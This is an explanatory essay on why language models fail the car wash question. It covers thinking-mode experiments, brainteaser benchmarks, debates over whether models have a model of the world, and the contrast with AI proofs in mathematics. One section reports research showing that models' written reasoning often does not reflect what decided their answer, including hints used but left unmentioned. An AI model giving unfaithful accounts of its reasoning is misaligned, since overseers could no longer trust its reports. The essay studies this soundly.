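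Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test (2005) has three questions for which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the person has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. Of the 3,428 people Frederick tested, 17% got all three questions right and 33% got none.

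The car wash question is similar. The short distance suggests walking, but a moment's thought rules it out. Rapidata's respondents had little time or reason to check their answers, which is consistent with 28.5% of them choosing walking. The theory also predicts that fewer people would choose walking if they had more time or a reward for being right, but Opper's survey did not test this.

Psychologists disagree about how distinct the two kinds of thinking are. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer the bat-and-ball problem under time pressure while remembering an unrelated pattern, then let them reconsider. Many whose final answer was right had already given it the first time, so quick answers aren't always careless.

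The comparison with models is looser still. A model computes its thinking tokens the same way it computes its reply. Thinking mode gives it more steps and more text to refer back to, which is more like giving a person scratch paper than switching on a second system. A model can also answer such puzzles well without scratch paper. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski gave problems like Frederick's to a series of OpenAI models. The models made more of the tempting mistakes as they grew larger, but the ChatGPT models mostly avoided them, even when the researchers kept them from writing out their reasoning.

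### The car wash question with thinking on and off

In the most controlled comparison, *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, the 100-meter question with five of the system prompts from the earlier study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jo ran each prompt 20 times with thinking off and 20 times with it on, at a temperature of 0.7.

| System prompt | "Walk" out of 20, thinking off | "Walk" out of 20, thinking on |
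|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 17 |
| Role | 18 | 18 |
| Role and format | 20 | 20 |
| Role and facts | 20 | 17 |
| Role, format and facts | 20 | 17 |

Jo concludes that thinking does not fix the failure, though it helped slightly. The model recommended driving in nine of 100 runs with thinking on and one of 100 with it off. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The number of "walk" answers fell only with the two prompts that gave the car's location. The STAR format, which had greatly helped Sonnet 4.5, produced only wrong answers when Jo combined it with the role alone.

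Jo nearly published the opposite conclusion after a first attempt that limited replies to 1,024 tokens. In that attempt, thinking seemed to reduce the rate of wrong answers, to as little as 45% with one prompt. Jo then read the 35 thinking-mode replies that contained no recommendation and found that 31 had hit the limit mid-reasoning. When Jo raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, most of those runs also ended in "walk".

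Results from one small model cannot settle the matter, and a larger model in the same family behaved differently. When Li and colleagues made Qwen3-14B answer immediately, its log-odds of +12.0 implied that it would answer "drive" about once in 160,000 draws. With thinking on and no system prompt, the same model answered correctly in 15 of Wang's 20 runs. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern, favoring driving only when it had to answer immediately. The tests differed in other ways too, but they suggest that written reasoning can move an answer toward or away from driving.

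Evidence on commercial models comes from two sources. Wunderlich reports ten runs from February 2026 for each of several models sold in reasoning and non-reasoning versions. *The Carwash Test, Part II* reports one run per setting in consumer apps on May 3, using Horrocks's 100-foot wording.

| Model | Test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | February | 0 of 10 right | 8 of 10 right |
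| Kimi K2 | February | 0 of 10 right | 2 of 10 right |
| Sonar Pro | February | 4 of 10 right | 0 of 10 right |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 | May | Wrong | Right |
| GPT-5.4 | May | Wrong | Wrong |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | May | Wrong | Right |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | May | Wrong | Wrong |
| Qwen3.6-27B | May | Right | Right |
| Kimi K2.6 | May | Wrong | Wrong |

The Grok 4.1 result is the strongest evidence in Hay's favor, because chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. However, the February rows compare separately sold versions, which may differ in ways other than the use of thinking. Sonar's apparent decline means little, because Sonar Pro's correct answers did not rest on the need to bring the car. Horrocks calls the thinking setting the only variable in the ChatGPT runs, but the four replies with thinking off were identical and may have come from one source.

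Users reported similar switches in online discussions in February. One wrote that, with reasoning set to medium, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both recommended driving, which neither had done in any of Opper's ten runs at default settings. The same user reported that GPT-5.2 recommended walking even with reasoning set to high, then recommended driving after being told that the car was at home. These anecdotal reports rest on single replies, and people are more likely to post surprising results.

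### Thinking mode on other everyday questions

*BrainBench* tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on its 100 brainteasers with and without thinking. Thinking raised their accuracy by 3.3 and 3.0 percentage points, respectively, but the changes varied widely by category.

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social intent | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Answer already stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
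| Default assumption | 0.0 | +20.0 |
| Implicit physical constraint | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Semantic scope | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Naive physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |
| All questions | +3.3 | +3.0 |

Tang calls the losses an "overthinking paradox", in which a model's first answer is right and further reasoning leads it to a wrong one. That can happen, but each of the two large losses appeared in only one model, naive physics in GPT-5.4 and semantic scope in Claude Opus 4.6. The results seem consistent with three runs per question, which would give each category about 15 answers. A 20-point change could then come from one question if its answer changed in all three runs.

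The gains on social intent are more convincing because both models show them. They are also plausible, because a model that first takes a sarcastic remark literally can use extra text to consider what the speaker meant. On questions like the car wash one, GPT-5.4 gave two more correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 gave one fewer. The overall gains are also uncertain, each with a margin of error of about seven points if every answer is treated as independent.

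### Reasons that do not produce the answer

Thinking can help only if the answer depends on it, and some of the explanations Opper recorded in February suggest that the answer often does not.

Perplexity's Sonar is the clearest example. Its argument about the energy needed to produce a walker's food was about 200 words long and cited studies by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Sonar gave this argument both when it chose driving on the first call and when it chose walking on the ten later calls, so the argument cannot have determined which answer it chose.

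Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the relevant fact by mentioning that an automatic wash could be a reason to take the car, but it still recommended walking. Similarly, in the reasoning that Jo describes in detail, Qwen3-8B compared walking speed, weather and effort, and briefly raised the possibility that the car might already be parked near the car wash. It then recommended walking without settling where the car was.

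Wunderlich does not say whether these models filled in their choice before or after their reasoning. If the choice came first, the reasoning was a justification written afterward; otherwise, the choice did not follow from the reasoning.

Researchers call stated reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by putting hints about the answer into questions, then looking at cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a user who read the reasoning would not have learned why the model chose its answer.

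Jo summarizes several 2026 studies that examined models' internal workings. Cox and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations just before it began to reason. On most tasks the classifiers scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and altering the activations flipped the answer more than half the time. Scalena and colleagues found a point within chains of reasoning after which further steps no longer affected the answer.

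Despite these results, written reasoning can still affect a model's answer. GPT-OSS-120B did far better on competition mathematics at its high reasoning setting than at its low one, which would be very unlikely if its answers were fixed in advance. Reasoning probably matters most when a problem needs intermediate results that the model cannot compute in one step. The car wash question needs hardly any, so a model can strongly favor one answer before it starts writing.

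Jo looked for such a preference in Qwen3-8B with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer plain questions about another model's activations. Jo gave the oracle activations from just before the recommendation and asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle answered "walk" for 10 of the 16 runs that later recommended walking and for 5 of the 6 that later recommended driving. On unrelated prompts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

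Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. But the oracle's answers did not predict which recommendation the model would give, so the oracle may tend to answer "walk" for any text about a short trip. Jo checked that it was not just repeating nearby words, but did not try it on another walk-or-drive question, such as a trip to a distant coffee shop. The oracle was also very sensitive to the wording of the question. It succeeded in only two of 16 cases when asked an open question about the model's answer, even when the activations included that answer, compared with 11 of 16 when the question named both options.

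### Four readings of the failure

Researchers and commentators have explained errors like these in four main ways, which lead to different predictions.

| Reading | Who holds it | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack a model of the world | Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis | Basic errors across many subjects, with new ones turning up as developers fix the old ones |
| Models have the knowledge but do not call it up | Wu and colleagues | Right answers once something brings the fact into play |
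| Models weigh the cue and the constraint on one scale | Li and colleagues | Answers that shift with the strength of the cue, even where the constraint should settle the matter |
| The errors fade as models improve | Scott Alexander | Fewer errors in each generation, including on unfamiliar questions |

In this debate, a model of the world is an internal representation of things and how they change, which a system can use to predict the results of an action. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Davis, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that GPT-3 had no such model. In one of their tests, they gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Marcus has since extended the criticism to models that write out their reasoning. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he called a paper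 by Apple researchers on such models "pretty devastating to LLMs", but granted that the paper's argument had a weakness.

The car wash failures fit this view well, and so does another challenge that IBM describes. Phil Nguyen, who makes comic videos, asked assistants how to drink from a cup that was sealed at the top and open at the bottom. They answered that nobody could. When Nguyen turned the cup over on camera, ChatGPT concluded that it must be reversible. Nguyen was looking for funny failures, so the videos do not show how common they are.

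The strongest evidence against Marcus and Davis is that many of these errors are easy to correct. When the question stated the constraint, all ten models on CORE-100 were right at least 95% of the time, so they could work out what it implied for the choice. Without that help, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the human raters. Marcus and Davis could reasonably reply that answering correctly when told the relevant fact is different from tracking the world unaided. But that reply makes their claim hard to refute unless they specify which success would count against it.

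Wu and colleagues describe the problem as one of "elicitation, not competence". Their best evidence is the re-questioning experiment, in which four models correctly explained more than 90% of the problems they had identified but gone along with. *BrainBench* offers the same explanation for the car wash error. This explanation fits the CORE-100 result, but not the answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned that the car had to be driven through the wash and still chose walking. GLM-5.1 identified the problem early in 44% of SaliTrap items and still did the task. In such cases the model had retrieved the relevant knowledge, but that knowledge did not determine its answer.

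Li and colleagues' reading explains these cases better, because a fact can enter the calculation and still be outweighed. Their best evidence is the parallel curves for the car wash and the coffee shop. The pattern held for all seven models in two further scenarios, filling a car's tank and replacing a flat tire. It was less regular in their tests of prices and of carrying heavy purchases, where correlations between the curves ranged from 0.51 to 0.94. A model that favored driving equally at every distance would contradict their reading, but none of the seven did this.

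The curves are limited evidence because they cover only immediate answers by open-weight models. GPT-OSS-120B's written replies were much worse than its curve would suggest, so a single scale for the immediate answer does not fully explain what happens when a model reasons first. The curves also do not explain where the weights come from. A constraint that a model has but barely weighs is close to one that it fails to recall, so Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues may be describing much the same failure.

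Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued in 2022 that these errors fade as models get larger. *My Bet* describes a cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI, a critic, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that it fails, and a larger model later succeeds at them. Alexander backed this view with a bet about image generators and declared victory in 2025. *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* argues that people don't have tidy models of the world either, only messy habits of thought that approximate such models when they work well. To illustrate this, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old. The fact that 28.5% of adults chose walking also supports this argument.

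The long-run trend supports Alexander. GPT-5.4 scored 31 points higher than GPT-4o on *BrainBench*, and the best SimpleBench score has more than doubled since o1-preview's 41.7%. On SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 avoided 54.8% of traps, compared with 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 avoided 45.5%, compared with 41.2% for GPT-5.4. The bet was originally about size, but not all of these gains come from size, because developers have also changed how they train models to reason.

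Progress has not been steady, however. GPT-5 was right in seven of Opper's ten runs, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right. DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided fewer of SaliTrap's traps than the older DeepSeek R1, even though Wu and colleagues had used R1 to help select difficult items. A few reversals do not refute a claim about the long run, but they are a reason not to assume that the next version of a model will have fixed a given error. A good test of Alexander's view would now need new questions of the same kind, because later models may have seen the original car wash question.

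### Theorems and car washes

The puzzle became sharper in 2026, when AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses a counterexample that came from Claude Fable. In November a research system running a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, according to Scott Aaronson's post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*

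The models behind the proofs are mostly different from those that failed the car wash question. The failures in Opper's and Jo's tests came from public models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, and none of the car wash tests included the unreleased models behind the proofs. Claude Fable 5 comes closest to appearing in both the proofs and the car wash tests, and it recommended driving in the one session that included it.

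The contrast does appear within single models at a lower level of mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B scored 92.5% on competition problems at its high reasoning setting, but recommended driving in only one of Opper's ten runs at its default setting. In spring 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that Claude Opus 4.7 could rework a 100,000-line program "and yet tells me to walk to this car wash" (quoted in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*). However, Opus 4.7 recommended driving in one of Opper's later sessions and walking in another.

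Karpathy argues that models improve fastest where a computer can check their work. During reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and developers reward its successes. These rewards are easy to automate for code that must pass tests or mathematics with known answers. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), which a model drafted from the talk, adds that developers also have to give a task attention in training. A program can check the answer "drive" to the car wash question as easily as it can check a sum, so such questions probably lacked developers' attention before February.

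Checking also helps after training. A system searching for a proof can make many attempts and keep one that a proof checker accepts. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, and it solved or made progress on 372, or about 9%. Someone asking about a car wash gets one reply, and nothing filters it out if it is wrong.

Mathematical problems also usually state everything the solver may assume, whereas the car wash question leaves out the fact that decides it. Even so, when Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues added one irrelevant clause to school-level word problems in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), the accuracy of models at the time fell by as much as 65%. Writing long proofs and ignoring the short distance in the car wash question may therefore depend on different parts of a model's training, and a high score on one is weak evidence about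 the other.
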